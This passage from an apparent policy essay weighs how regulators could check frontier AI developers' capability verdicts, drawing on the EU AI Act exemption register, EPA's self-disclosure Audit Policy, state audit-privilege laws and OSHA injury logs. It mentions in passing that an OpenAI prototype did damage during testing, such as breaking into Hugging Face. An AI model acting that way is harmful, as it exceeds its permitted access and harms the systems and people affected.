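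The register wouldn't identify every violator, because employers that don't use hiring software would have no entry either. Someone would still have to work out which employers use it, and an employer can do so without outsiders knowing. The EU makes this easier by placing the duty on the company that sells the system. Sellers have to advertise, so a researcher can compare their product pages with the database.

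A registered exemption also commits the company to a position before anyone complains. In New York, an employer can wait until an official asks and then choose the most convenient explanation. In the EU, a company that registers its product as "preparatory" but advertises that it ranks candidates gives the authority a reason to investigate.

Together, the entries also show how often companies rely on each condition. If 900 of 1,000 exempt hiring systems relied on the condition for preparatory work, the Commission would have reason to ask whether that condition was too loose. Article 6(7) requires the Commission to delete a condition if there is "concrete and reliable evidence" that doing so is necessary to maintain protection. The count wouldn't be sufficient evidence, but it would show officials which assessments to request.

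Since the amendment, though, the EU's register will probably be more useful for identifying companies to question than for showing that they wrongly claimed an exemption. Outsiders can see that a company claimed an exemption and under which condition, but only an authority can demand the document that explains why.

### From uses to capabilities

The EU's exemption depends heavily on what a company intends its product to do. The interview company can decide to leave out scoring, say so in its instructions and build the software that way. A frontier developer can't determine what its model is capable of by deciding what the model is for. OpenAI didn't intend its models to break into Hugging Face, but nobody could tell from that whether they were able to.

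A capability verdict is also harder to check. A customer who uses interview software for an afternoon can often tell whether it ranks people. To check a verdict on biological weapons, a virologist might need a version of the model that rarely refuses, a set of difficult tests and several weeks. The developer could also have good reasons to keep some test questions secret, whereas explaining why a hiring tool is exempt rarely helps anyone do harm. A box naming one of four conditions would therefore be of little use for a capability verdict.

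The Commission's argument about cost is much weaker for frontier models. Annex III may cover thousands of products, many from small firms, while only a dozen or so developers publish frontier safety frameworks. These developers already write long assessments for their own committees, so publishing a summary would cost them little more.

The timing of registration would also have to change. The EU requires a company to register a system only when it is about to put the system on the market or into service. That works for hiring software, which can't affect applicants until someone uses it, but OpenAI's prototype did its damage during testing, before this requirement would have applied.

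## Do rewards for self-reporting bring serious violations to light?

A public register would depend on what developers report, and a developer may benefit from not looking for dangerous capabilities or from keeping quiet about them. Environmental regulators have long had similar trouble with polluters. Since 1995 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has offered lower penalties to companies that find their own violations, report them promptly and correct them. Nearly 28,000 facilities had made such reports by 2020. But economists who examined the first few years of reports found that companies had mostly reported missing paperwork and had disclosed very little pollution.

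### What a company must do, and what it gets

EPA calls the offer its Audit Policy. Supporters saw it as a cheap way to improve compliance, while opponents, Stafford notes, feared it would protect polluters and give them less reason to obey the law.

An EPA penalty usually has two parts. One punishes the company according to the "gravity" of the violation, and the other takes back the money the company saved by breaking the law. The policy reduces only the gravity part. As EPA now sets out the terms, a company pays nothing for gravity if it meets nine conditions:

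- It found the violation through an audit or a system for managing compliance.
- It found the violation voluntarily, and not through monitoring that the law already required.
- It told EPA in writing within 21 days.
- It did so before a regulator would probably have found the violation anyway.
- It corrected the violation, in most cases within 60 days of finding it.
- It took steps to prevent a recurrence.
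- It had not committed the same or a closely related violation at that facility in the past three years, or as part of a pattern across its facilities in the past five.
- The violation caused no serious harm, posed no imminent danger and did not break an existing order or settlement.
- It cooperated with the agency.

A company that meets every condition except the first gets 75% off the gravity penalty. Suppose a factory saved $20,000 by not testing its waste and faces a gravity penalty of $100,000. It owes at most the $20,000 it saved if a regular audit uncovers the lapse, and up to $45,000 if a manager finds it by chance. Either way, EPA will not recommend criminal prosecution as long as the company acted in good faith.

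EPA has a good reason to keep collecting what firms save by violating the rules. Pfaff, Sanchirico and colleagues (2002), in *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, imagine a firm that knows the agency checks its smokestack every December. If EPA waived the whole penalty, the firm could switch off its pollution controls each January, claim to discover this in November and keep the money it had saved.

The policy has changed little since EPA revised it in 2000. That revision lengthened the reporting deadline from 10 days to 21 and, according to FindLaw's *Environmental Law News Bulletin*, changed how the policy treats companies that have several facilities or have newly acquired one. Since 2008, new owners have had more generous terms for violations they inherit.

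In its guidance, EPA (2021) explains that the 21-day reporting period begins when any employee or agent has an objectively reasonable basis for believing that a violation may have occurred. The company need not be certain, and it can report that it "may have" broken the law. If it finds a violation at one site and runs identical equipment at another, it should report the possible violation there too.

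The rule on voluntary discovery excludes many violations. For example, water permits require factories to sample what they discharge, so a factory generally gets no discount for a violation that this sampling reveals. By contrast, EPA has used the exclusion for serious harm fewer than a dozen times since 1995, including once after a release that forced a community to evacuate and once after an employee's death.

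Since December 2015, companies have filed most disclosures through EPA's eDisclosure website. If a company reports a routine breach of the "right-to-know" law, which requires companies to tell the authorities what hazardous chemicals they hold, and certifies that it meets all the conditions, the system immediately and automatically confirms that it owes no penalty. These breaches include missing forms, and EPA only spot-checks the cases. For most other violations, such as illegal emissions, the company gets a letter of acknowledgement. EPA then decides whether to reduce the penalty only if it later considers taking action, so the company may never get an answer.

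### Batteries, forms and very little pollution

EPA has often cited the number of disclosures as proof that the policy works. Pfaff and colleagues looked at what companies had disclosed. Of the 600 violations described in a 1998 EPA newsletter, 511 came from one telephone company, GTE, which had failed to tell state agencies and fire departments about batteries containing sulphuric acid at 229 sites.

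To find out whether GTE was typical, they took the self-disclosed violations in EPA's paper files from 1994 to 1999 and sorted them by the agency's own codes. They then compared these cases with two sets of ordinary cases: those EPA handled in its in-house courts ("administrative") and those it took to federal court ("civil").

| | Self-disclosed | Administrative | Civil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting and record-keeping violations | 91.5% | 17.7% | 3.7% |
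| Failure to notify authorities under one section of the right-to-know law | 58.0% | 0.03% | 0% |
| Unauthorised discharges under the main section of the Clean Water Act | 0.03% | 11.0% | 4.4% |
| Average fine | $5,674 | $17,800 | $527,236 |

Missing paperwork can be dangerous, since firefighters need to know what is inside a burning building. Pfaff and colleagues therefore used fines as a rough measure of severity, taking the penalty EPA proposed before any discount. By this measure, self-disclosed violations were milder than other violations of the same law, except under two reporting rules. For failures to file toxic-release forms, for example, the average proposed penalty was $13,103 among disclosers and $19,845 in administrative cases. There were too few self-disclosed air pollution cases to compare.

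The comparison doesn't show what companies were hiding, because nobody has a list of all violations. EPA also chooses which ordinary cases to pursue and may favour serious ones, so the gap probably overstates how unusual the disclosures were. But EPA's choice of cases can hardly explain why the disclosures included almost no emissions violations. If companies had been reporting whatever their audits found, at least a modest share of the disclosures should have involved pollution.

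### Why the discount favours small confessions

Pfaff and colleagues offer several explanations, and the most convincing follows from the way EPA calculates the discount. Let F be the full penalty, x the share of it that punishes gravity, and p the chance that EPA finds the violation without the company's help. A company that reports pays only the savings part, (1 − x)F. One that stays silent expects to pay pF. If it cares only about money, it reports when:

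x > 1 − p

F has dropped out, so a larger penalty doesn't encourage reporting unless its gravity share also rises. If EPA would find one violation in five, that share has to exceed 80%. GTE had saved only $52,264 by not filing, and the gravity part of its penalty was $2.38 million, or 98% of the total.

Suppose a factory saved $600,000 by not replacing a filter and would owe another $400,000 for the gravity of the violation. It would pay $600,000 if it reported the violation and $200,000 on average if it stayed silent. Pollution often saves a company real money and a missing form rarely does, so the policy attracts reports of missing forms. The direct evidence for this is thin, because Pfaff and colleagues could separate the two parts of the penalty in only eight cases, including GTE's. In six of them, the savings made up 2% or less of the total penalty.

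Another possibility is that the law already requires companies to monitor their emissions, so voluntary audits find little more. This can't be the full explanation, because EPA's ordinary enforcement uncovered many illegal emissions despite the required monitoring.

Some disclosures may also be "red herrings", the decoys that Pfaff and Sanchirico warned about in their earlier article. Pfaff and colleagues had no direct evidence of this, but they add that processing every minor disclosure leaves a regulator less time for serious cases, so the policy might even do harm.

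### Do inspections prompt companies to confess?

If companies report mainly when they expect EPA to catch them, more enforcement should produce more disclosures. Short and Toffel (2008) found this pattern in *Coerced Confessions*. Facilities were more likely to disclose violations if EPA or a state had recently taken one of several enforcement measures against them. They were also more likely to do so if they had immunity from prosecution for the violations they disclosed.

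*Coming Clean...and Cleaning Up?* (Toffel and Short, 2007) lists the measures as inspections, prosecutions and campaigns aimed at particular groups of facilities. In one campaign, EPA wrote to small steel mills inviting them to report violations before it stepped up inspections. The threat may not be the only reason such measures work, because an inspector's visit can also teach a manager what to look for.

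Stafford (2007), in *Should You Turn Yourself In?*, found a similar result for hazardous waste. Among roughly 631,000 regulated facilities, those inspected more often over the previous five years were more likely to disclose a violation in 2001. State laws that waive penalties also raised disclosure, while laws that only keep audit documents confidential had no measurable effect.

One study contradicts these findings. It compared 551 companies that used the Audit Policy in fiscal years 1999 and 2000 with 551 chosen at random from the thousands that EPA had caught breaking the law. Inspections and enforcement actions did not make a company more likely to use the policy. The study did confirm that companies used the policy more to disclose violations of reporting requirements than to disclose illegal emissions, and that large companies used it more than small ones.

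The choice of comparison group may explain much of the conflict. EPA catches many violators by inspecting them, so companies it has caught have probably had more inspections than most. Suppose inspectors had recently visited 30% of disclosers, 30% of caught violators and 10% of all companies. Comparing disclosers with caught violators would show no effect, even though disclosers were inspected at three times the usual rate. Stafford compared disclosers with all hazardous-waste facilities, 89% of which regulators had not inspected in five years.

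This explanation is incomplete, however. According to Toffel and Short, Stretesky and Gabriel (2005) also used companies that regulators had caught as their comparison group, but looked only at air pollution, and found more disclosure in industries and regions with many inspections. A company may react more to what happens to its neighbours and competitors than to its own last inspection, or the air programme may differ from the others.

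Inspections probably encourage disclosure. But the studies that support this mostly count disclosures regardless of severity, so they don't show that more inspections would have brought illegal emissions to light. More inspections raise p in the formula above, which lowers the gravity share at which confession pays. But a company with very large savings would still stay silent unless it was almost sure that EPA would catch it.

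Enforcement now seems to be weakening. *EPA Memo Emphasizes “Compliance First” Enforcement Approach* (Sidley, 2025) reports that in December 2025 EPA told its enforcement staff to seek compliance by the quickest and cheapest means, including incentives for audits and disclosure. In *EPA Shift to Prioritize Compliance Seen Easing Enforcement Focus* (Bloomberg Law, 2025), lawyers said this need not mean less enforcement, but some environmental advocates expected more illegal pollution. By September 2026, *The Trump EPA Is a Toothless Friend of Polluting Industries, Analysis Shows* (Aldhous, 2026) was describing the agency's retreat from protecting air and water. If Toffel and Stafford are right, an agency that relies more on voluntary disclosure will undermine that disclosure by inspecting less.

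### What disclosers did afterwards

Reporting a minor violation could still be valuable if the company then runs its plant better. The policy asks companies to audit themselves regularly, and an audit might catch a corroded tank before it leaks. If so, regulators could inspect companies that self-report less often and spend the time elsewhere.

Regulators do seem to inspect facilities less after they disclose violations. Stafford took the 325 hazardous-waste facilities that had disclosed a violation in 2001 and looked at inspections in 2002. Facilities that expect an inspection are more likely to disclose, so she estimated the facility's decision to disclose and the regulator's decision to inspect together. For a typical facility, disclosure cut the chance of an inspection from 1.87% to 0.04%. For a typical facility with a recent violation on record, it cut the chance from 15.33% to 0.08%.

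Such a large reward makes the red-herring strategy plausible. A facility with a poor record could report a missing label, then commit a worse violation during a year almost free of inspections. Stafford didn't test whether any facility had done this, but with only 5 disclosers in every 10,000 facilities, she thought the overall danger was small. She added that advertising the reward might attract more such disclosers. Her exact percentages are somewhat uncertain because they come from a few hundred disclosers and a single year of inspections.

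The most careful test of what happened at the plants is *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, a working paper by Toffel and Short (2008). Among facilities covered by the Clean Air Act, they matched 688 disclosers with facilities that had not disclosed, for a total of 19,986 facilities. Each match was in the same industry as the discloser and had the same number of inspections, violations and enforcement actions in each of the two years before the disclosure. They then followed both groups for up to five years.

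They measured pollution by the number of "one-time releases" of toxic chemicals, such as those from a ruptured tank, which better maintenance could plausibly prevent. After disclosing, facilities had 20% fewer of these releases than the comparison group would suggest, or about 0.35 fewer a year against an earlier average of 1.7. Inspections fell by 17%.

These averages combined facilities with good and bad compliance records, and the results for the two groups differed. Among facilities with no recorded violations or enforcement actions in the year of disclosure or the two years before it, disclosers had 23% fewer releases and 23% fewer inspections than non-disclosers. Among facilities with a worse record, disclosers had 7% fewer releases, which wasn't statistically significant, and there was no clear difference in inspections. The evidence that the two groups differed on releases was borderline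 (p = 0.06), so these results don't prove that poor performers never improve. But they give a regulator little reason to trust a company with a bad record just because it has reported a violation.

In the final version, Toffel and Short (2011) report better compliance and environmental performance among companies that disclosed violations, and conclude that the reduction in inspections was justified. Compliance records alone would be poor evidence for this, since inspectors who visit less often find fewer violations. The data on pollutant releases are more persuasive, although companies report those figures themselves.

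Selection is harder to rule out. Two matched plants may have similar records, but one may have just hired a capable environmental manager who both reported the old violations and fixed the tanks. In that case the manager caused the improvement, and offering the same discount to other plants might achieve nothing. A regulator could still use disclosure to identify which plants were improving, which is close to Toffel and Short's interpretation.

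In a related 2010 article, Short and Toffel asked when facilities keep their promise to police themselves. Facilities were more likely to do so if they were under close surveillance, or if they had made the promise without an explicit threat of punishment. Those with poor records were again less likely to follow through. This complicates the case for inspections, because the pressure that gets a company to report violations may not lastingly change how it runs its plant.

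The two studies differ on which companies regulators reward. Stafford found the larger reduction in inspections among facilities with poor records, while Toffel and Short found a clear reduction only among those with clean ones. They studied different laws, and Stafford looked one year ahead while Toffel and Short looked five. Regulators may inspect poor performers less for a year and then go back to inspecting them as before. The studies also define a poor record differently. Stafford counted violations over five years, and Toffel and Short used a different measure.

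A study of 178 chemical plants found no benefit from the policy. Plants that used it had much the same trend in toxic emissions afterwards as plants that didn't, and formal enforcement actions were the best predictor of lower emissions. The sample was small and covered one industry, so the study could easily have missed a modest improvement. It also measured annual emissions, whereas Toffel and Short counted only accidents. Annual emissions include routine releases that a plant's permit may allow, so a plant could prevent several accidents without much changing the total.

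So the studies are compatible if self-policing prevents some accidents at well-run plants but does little to reduce routine pollution. That benefit is real but much smaller than EPA's count of disclosures suggests.

### What carries over to capability verdicts

A developer that understated a capability would be more like the factory with the broken filter than like GTE. The invented developer saves $50 million by wrongly classifying its model as below a threshold. Suppose a regulator could take back that $50 million and add a $10 million penalty, which it would waive if the developer came forward. Coming forward would cost the developer $50 million, and staying silent would cost $60 million multiplied by the chance of exposure. The developer would confess only if that chance exceeded five in six. An offer to waive California's $1 million fine would be an even weaker incentive to confess.

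A regulator that copied the Audit Policy should therefore expect developers to report late system cards and missing logs, but to report few wrong verdicts. It shouldn't treat the number of reports as a sign that the verdicts are sound.

Legal violations are also much easier to recognise. GTE had either told the fire department about its batteries or it hadn't, and sending the notice ended the violation. It is harder to establish whether a model can attack "many" hardened systems. A developer could sincerely deny that it had anything to disclose, and a regulator that offered leniency for a wrong verdict would first have to prove that the verdict was wrong. Correction is also harder, since a company can't take back model weights it has published. EPA can still reduce the penalty for a violation that can't be corrected, provided the company prevents a repeat, but that would be a lenient response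 to the release of a model that helps people make weapons.

EPA's definition of discovery is more useful. The deadline runs from when someone has good reason to think that a violation may have occurred, so a company can't delay reporting until it is certain. A similar rule for AI could require a developer to register a provisional finding within 21 days of learning that its model may have crossed a threshold. OpenAI made this kind of finding when it announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, and the firm classification followed 25 days later. The rule about identical equipment would also apply to AI, so a developer that discovered a flaw in a biology test would have to recheck every model it had cleared with that test.

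Once a law requires developers to follow their own frameworks, as California's does, tests that the framework prescribes are no longer voluntary. EPA's approach, which requires voluntary discovery, would then offer no discount for what those tests reveal. That seems right, because a developer shouldn't earn a reward for reporting the result of a compulsory test. The discount could instead go to a developer that tried a better method after release, found that its model was more capable than it had said and corrected its own entry. EPA's experience suggests that this discount would mostly attract developers that were already careful.

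An AI regulator also should not reward disclosure with fewer inspections. EPA had about 1.1 million facilities to oversee in 2002, so it had to choose which ones not to inspect. A regulator of a dozen or so frontier developers can inspect them all, and a developer's disclosure of a minor violation is an especially poor reason to inspect that developer less.

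## Does keeping self-audits confidential make companies look harder?

EPA's discount applies to violations that a company chooses to report. It does little to protect the audit report itself, which may list unfixed problems that the company would rather not show a prosecutor. In the 1990s, about half the American states passed laws meant to ease this worry. The main study of these laws found that pollution fell where companies could keep their audits confidential, and rose where they could also escape penalties altogether. This finding could be useful guidance for AI, but the evidence is weaker than the study's large estimates suggest.

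### Privilege and immunity

Under a self-audit privilege, officials and opponents in court can't demand a company's audit documents or use them against it. Audit immunity instead waives or reduces penalties for violations that the company finds, reports and corrects.

Colorado's 1994 law let companies keep self-audits confidential and gave them immunity from fines for violations they reported. In *Formal Opinion No. 98-3*, the state's attorney general (Norton, 1998) gave the example of an audit report noting that a holding tank is 25 years old and should be replaced within ten years. The state can still demand to know the tank's age, but the company can withhold the advice to replace it. If the audit also found that the company was breaking its permit, the company would owe no fine if it reported the violation promptly and worked with the state to correct it.

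The privilege has many exceptions. It doesn't cover anything the law requires a company to record or report, or anything inspectors find themselves. A judge can read the report in private and lift the privilege if the company was slow to comply, or if there was fraud or evidence of danger to the public. Under the statute text in FindLaw's *Implementation of environmental self-audit law*, evidence of a crime can also give the state access to the report, though the privilege still applies in civil cases.

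Norton concluded that regulators could still get any information they could get before. This reading was convenient, because Norton was defending Colorado's right to run federal pollution programmes after environmental groups had asked EPA to take one away. But the statute protects "any report, finding, communication, or opinion" that comes from a voluntary audit, and a company's lawyer could argue that a "finding" includes a measurement.

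### The trouble with the Coors example

Supporters of these laws often cited Coors, which Colorado fined after the brewer disclosed its own emissions. *Moving Beyond the Body Count and Toward Compliance* (1995), a law review note in favour of privilege, explains why the fine caused an outcry. EPA's guidance had called brewery emissions "negligible", and an influential California report implied that a brewery slightly larger than Coors's would release about 43 tons of organic vapours a year. Reason's *Tastes Great! More Polluting!* reports that Coors's 18-month audit found nearly 850 tons. Colorado fined Coors $1.05 million in July 1993 but later settled for $237,000, and Coors agreed to spend millions on pollution controls.

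State officials replied that the audit had never been voluntary. They had long suspected the brewery, and had issued its 1990 and 1991 permits on the understanding that it would study its emissions. If they were right, a law covering only voluntary audits might not have helped Coors. A privilege to keep the audit confidential would have been little use anyway, because Coors had chosen to disclose its findings and needed immunity from penalties instead.

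The fine didn't start the campaign either. In Westword's *Pollution Absolution*, a Coors spokesman said the company had supported the Colorado bill since 1989, four years before the fine. Oregon had already passed a privilege law in 1993, which other states used as a model.

In a 1993 survey of corporate lawyers cited in the law review note, a third considered audits risky. Yet 65% of the companies surveyed already had an audit programme, and another 18% planned one. For most of these companies, a privilege could change how deeply auditors looked or how frankly they wrote, but not whether the company audited.

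### Why EPA refused, and what OSHA did

EPA opposed both kinds of law. According to STERC's *Looking for Trouble?*, a guide for companies, EPA argued that privilege would "shield evidence of wrongdoing", hamper investigations of even the most serious violations and interfere with the public's right to know about hazards. It also thought the laws were unnecessary. In *Incentives for Self-Policing* (1995), EPA repeated its 1986 promise not to routinely ask for audit reports. It also said that a search of its criminal cases had found no prosecutions for violations that a company had discovered through an audit and disclosed.

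Some industry lawyers said that criminal investigators routinely seized audit documents. Their claim and EPA's could both be true, since EPA was counting audits that companies had disclosed, while the lawyers were worried about undisclosed ones. EPA's promise also allowed it to request information once it had independent evidence of a violation.

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which inspects American workplaces, adopted a similar compromise in its *Final Policy* (2000) on employers' voluntary self-audits. Its inspectors could previously demand an employer's audits and use them to find hazards. Under the new policy, they would ask for an audit only if they had an independent reason to investigate a particular hazard and thought the audit might be relevant.

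OSHA would not cite an employer that found a hazard in a self-audit, corrected it before an inspection or accident, and took steps to prevent a recurrence. If the employer was still correcting the hazard when inspectors arrived, OSHA could issue a citation but would treat the audit as evidence of good faith.

Many employers wanted OSHA to be completely banned from using their self-audits, but it refused. An inspector who has already found a hazard may need the audit to learn how far it extends. The government also has to show that an employer knew about a violation, and an audit may be the best evidence of that. Union representatives wanted employers to have to share audit results with workers before getting any credit for good faith. OSHA agreed that sharing was valuable but declined to require it.

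### Which way would pollution go?

In theory, a legal privilege that keeps self-audits confidential could reduce or increase pollution. *Statutory Rewards to Environmental Self-Auditing* (Guerrero and Innes, 2008) describes a firm that weighs the cost of auditing against what inspectors might find.

A hypothetical plant will have a leak it can't prevent. Inspectors have a one-in-five chance of catching the leak, and the fine is $1 million, so leaving it unreported costs $200,000 on average. Reporting it costs $150,000, but the plant will learn of the leak only if it audits itself. Inspectors also penalise careless maintenance, for which the plant expects to pay $30,000, or $100,000 if inspectors can read its audit report.

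Without a privilege, the plant expects to pay $250,000 if it audits and $230,000 if it doesn't, so it doesn't audit. A privilege cuts what it expects to pay if it audits to $180,000, so it will spend up to $50,000 on an audit. But a plant that would have audited anyway now has less reason to maintain its equipment.

Complete immunity weakens this incentive much more. The plant will buy a $120,000 valve to prevent a leak if it would owe $150,000 for reporting one, but if it would owe nothing, the valve saves it only the cost of cleaning up.

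### What happened in the states

To find out which effects were stronger, Guerrero and Innes followed manufacturing industries in all 50 states from 1989 to 2003. The fullest results are in a later version, a chapter of Guerrero's *Essays in Regulatory Economics* (2011). The chapter covers 92 industries and measures the number of clean-air inspections and company-reported releases of 172 toxic air pollutants.

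The method compares each industry in each state with itself before and after the law changed, while allowing for nationwide changes from year to year. For example, Ohio adopted its laws in 1997, so the study tests whether Ohio's chemical makers then cut their releases by more than chemical makers in states whose laws had stayed the same. It also adjusts for differences in industry size, income, politics and state spending.

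| Estimated effect | Privilege | Adding complete immunity to privilege |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic air releases | 35% lower | 27% higher |
| Releases of carcinogens | About 90% lower | Almost 90% higher |
| Inspections | 13–23% lower | 17–23% higher |

The figures for releases are percentages of the sample average, and apply to laws that cover only civil and administrative cases. Extending privilege to criminal cases cancelled about two-thirds of the reduction in toxic releases, while extending immunity to them cancelled more than half of the increase. Guerrero suggests that managers fear prosecution so much that criminal immunity gets them to audit. This is plausible, but Guerrero offered the explanation after seeing the results.

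The 2008 draft, which used a broader set of chemicals, gave smaller estimates of a 15.7% fall in releases under privilege and an 11.7% rise under immunity. It also found benefits from limited immunity, meaning state policies modelled on EPA's discount. These benefits were no longer consistent in the later version, and the abstract of the published article, *Self-Policing Statutes* (Guerrero and Innes, 2013), reports benefits only from privilege.

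### How far to trust the result

Twenty of the 26 states with these laws had both privilege and complete immunity. In those states, the estimated effects of privilege and immunity nearly cancel out, leaving toxic releases about 8% lower and carcinogens almost unchanged. The case for privilege alone therefore depends heavily on Arkansas, Illinois, Indiana and Oregon, which had privilege without complete immunity. If a few large plants in Illinois closed or changed their processes for unrelated reasons, the estimate for privilege could reflect those changes rather than the law.

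The carcinogen estimate is also too large to believe. Keeping audit reports confidential might lead a company to fix some leaks, but it is hard to see how it could eliminate nine-tenths of average releases. Guerrero notes that, in theory, privilege shouldn't encourage audits unless companies also get some relief from penalties. EPA's discount may have provided that relief, but it is still odd that the most favourable estimate is for the states that offered the least.

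Another possibility is that the laws changed what companies reported. When Coors looked harder, its known emissions rose to about 20 times what the California report implied, though it was brewing beer much as before. If immunity made other companies more willing to look and report, their figures would rise too, and the increase would appear in the study as more pollution. Guerrero argues that the government monitors these chemicals more closely than others. This should reduce the problem, but companies still supply the figures.

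Politics could explain some of the change in inspections. A state government that wanted to go easier on business might pass a privilege law and inspect less at the same time. The study adjusts for Republican voting and state budgets, and cites work by Stafford that found no link between environmental budgets and the adoption of these laws. But these checks could miss a new governor's change of priorities.

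Most versions of the study, including those that use data from individual plants, link privilege to lower pollution, which makes a modest benefit plausible. But Guerrero and Innes had no data on audits, so they inferred from the fall in pollution that companies were looking harder. The results for immunity are a reason to be wary of a general amnesty, though they could partly reflect more honest reporting.

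### Would confidentiality help with AI?

Suppose a tester at an AI company writes to a colleague that two days of elicitation on a biology test was too little, and that another week would probably push the model over the threshold. The company classifies the model as below the threshold anyway. If someone later uses the model to make a weapon, the message will be strong evidence against the company. Its lawyers might tell staff to raise such doubts only by phone. The lawyers have reason to worry, because California's lawsuit against OpenAI depends partly on what OpenAI knew.

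A privilege might encourage staff to keep writing down their doubts about a classification, so that the people making the decision could read them. It might also encourage developers to run exploratory tests that no law or framework requires. But a virologist or regulator challenging the classification would want to see those same messages. OSHA's point about proving knowledge also applies here. California excuses a false statement about catastrophic risk if it was reasonable and made in good faith, and without internal messages the state would struggle to show that a statement failed that test.

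The argument for a privilege that encourages companies to look for problems is weaker for AI than it was for factories, because California already requires large developers to run the tests in their own frameworks, and a regulator can see when one is missing. A regulator can't easily tell when employees have stopped writing down their doubts, so encouraging candour is the better reason for a privilege. But the pollution studies don't cover candour. Anthropic has already published doubts about its own classifications without a privilege, although it may have kept more damaging ones to itself.

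### What could stay confidential

Colorado's line between facts and analysis doesn't work well for AI. Unlike the age of the holding tank, a test score exists only because someone ran the test, so a developer could call the score a "finding" of its audit and withhold it. The analysis matters too, because critics often dispute how a developer got from its scores to its verdict. A better approach is to keep confidential what people said while they were deciding, but not the test record or the final decision.

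| Material | Example | What the public sees | What a reviewer with legal access sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal deliberation | A message saying that two days of elicitation was too short | Nothing, except the main technical objections without names | The messages, if there is independent reason to doubt the verdict |
| Test record | Two days of elicitation, the scores and cutoffs, and any abandoned tests | Everything that is safe to publish | Everything |
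| Verdict | "Below the threshold", with the reasons and remaining doubts | Everything that is safe to publish | Everything |

With this division, the virologist doesn't need the tester's message. The test record shows that elicitation lasted two days, and the virologist can argue from experience that this is too short. Publishing the main objections is still useful, because an outsider may not think of them all. Publishing them would make some employees more cautious, but leaving out their names should help.

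Developers can keep self-audits from the public without keeping them from the state. California already receives private summaries of how developers assess the risks of using their models internally. A self-audit privilege would keep documents from the state as well, which is much harder to justify when the state is checking a developer's classification. OSHA's rule is a reasonable one to follow. A reviewer could not search through messages without a specific reason, but could demand them after finding, for example, that another laboratory got a much higher score on the same test.

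Any protection should also end if the developer ignores what it learns. Colorado withdraws its privilege from a company that doesn't act promptly to comply. An AI company could lose protection for the tester's message if it neither ran the extra week of tests nor recorded a good reason not to. The law would also have to let employees take such messages to the authorities, or it would undermine whistleblower protections in California and Illinois.

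The rules also need to cover timing, because a developer could run a test, dislike the result and only then call it a confidential audit. Alaska guards against this by requiring companies to schedule an audit and tell the agency its scope beforehand, according to STERC. An AI developer could similarly register the tests it planned to run and explain any missing from its results.

Attorney-client privilege may already give developers another way to keep audits confidential. Companies often involved lawyers in their environmental audits so that they could claim it, even though the lawyers contributed little and the claim might fail in court. An AI company could have its lawyers commission a difficult biology test in the same way. A law that protected internal deliberation should therefore also require the results of such a test to be registered, whoever commissioned it.

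## What do workplace injury records show about self-recorded harm?

Most American employers with more than ten workers must keep a log of work injuries, and they decide for themselves which injuries belong in it. The rule they apply is much more precise than OpenAI's definition of a Critical model. Even so, researchers who compared employers' reports with insurance claims found that employers had left out between a quarter and a half of the longer-lasting injuries in six states, and about two-thirds in Michigan.

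### Adhesive strips or stitches?

An injury is "recordable" if it happened because of work and led to death, days off, restricted duties, a transfer to another job, loss of consciousness or medical treatment beyond first aid. Employers must also record a few diagnoses, such as a broken bone or cancer, whatever the treatment. The federal rule, eCFR's *General recording criteria*, limits first aid to 14 listed kinds of treatment.

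Suppose a warehouse worker cuts a hand and is back at work the next morning. If a nurse closes the cut with adhesive strips, that is first aid and the employer doesn't have to record the injury. If the nurse uses stitches, that is medical treatment and the employer must record it. The employer must also record the injury if a doctor recommends stitches and the worker refuses them. A non-prescription dose of a painkiller counts as first aid, but a prescription-strength dose of the same drug counts as medical treatment.

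Two honest managers should therefore reach the same answer, whereas honest people could disagree about what counts as "many hardened systems". But the rule depends on the treatment rather than the wound, so an employer who wants to record fewer injuries could send workers to a clinic that prefers adhesive strips to stitches. The rule also leaves some judgement to the employer, who may decide which opinion is more authoritative if two doctors disagree about whether a worker should stay at home.

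Employers classify their own workplace injuries, and nobody outside the company approves the entries in the injury log. Under eCFR's *Other OSHA Injury and Illness Recordkeeping Requirements*, a company executive must certify each year that they have examined the log and reasonably believe the annual summary is correct and complete. The employer posts the summary at the workplace from February to April. Current and former employees and their union can also request the log, which the employer must provide by the end of the next business day.

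So the worker who needed stitches in their hand can check whether the injury was recorded. The nearest equivalent in AI is probably Anthropic's practice of showing unredacted Risk Reports to at least 200 employees.

### Finding the missing injuries

The Bureau of Labor Statistics surveys a sample of employers every year and uses their logs to estimate how many injuries occur. Many injured workers also claim workers' compensation, the insurance that pays their medical bills and part of their lost wages. These claims provide a second record of injuries, and workers have a financial reason to file them.

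*How Much Work-Related Injury and Illness is Missed* (Rosenman, Kalush and colleagues, 2006) matched the two lists person by person for Michigan from 1999 to 2001, using names, ages, employers and dates. It covered injuries and illnesses that kept people off work for more than seven days. The survey gave an estimate of 30,800 such cases, while the two lists together gave 79,379, so the survey had missed 61%. Adding an estimate of the cases missing from both lists raised the total to 95,033 and the share the survey missed to 68%.

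The estimate of cases on neither list uses capture–recapture, a method biologists developed to count wild animals. Boden and Ozonoff (2008), in *Capture–Recapture Estimates of Nonfatal Workplace Injuries and Illnesses*, applied it to six other states, including Washington. The compensation system there had 200,254 injuries, and 104,664 of them, or 52%, were also in the survey. If the survey also included 52% of the injuries missing from the compensation system, then the 5,648 injuries found only in the survey are 52% of that group, and about 5,160 injuries are on neither list.

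The table gives their estimates after adjusting for differences between workers, injuries and employers.

| State | Share in the compensation system | Share in the employer survey | Share in the survey if the lists are strongly linked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington | 93% | 55% | 52% |
| West Virginia | 91% | 76% | 71% |
| Oregon | 77% | 56% | 45% |
| Wisconsin | 75% | 65% | 53% |
| New Mexico | 67% | 51% | 37% |
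| Minnesota | 65% | 68% | 53% |

The basic method assumes that an injury on one list is no more likely than any other to be on the second. This is probably wrong, because the same manager may fill in both forms, and an injury that a worker never mentions will rarely reach either list. If the lists are linked this way, the true undercount is larger than the basic method suggests. To allow for this, the last column assumes that the odds of a compensation report are five times as high for an injury that is in the survey as for one that is not.

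Some errors exaggerate the undercount. For example, a misspelt name can make a recorded injury look like a missing one. Rosenman and colleagues also tried matching companies instead of people, and assumed wherever they could that different lists described the same injuries. On that assumption, the survey contained 74% of cases. This test is very lenient, since a company that logged ten injuries while ten other workers filed claims would appear to have recorded every injury. But I think their estimate of 869,034 injuries and illnesses a year in Michigan, three times the official figure, is too high, because it applies the undercount for long absences to every injury, including those that caused no lost work time.

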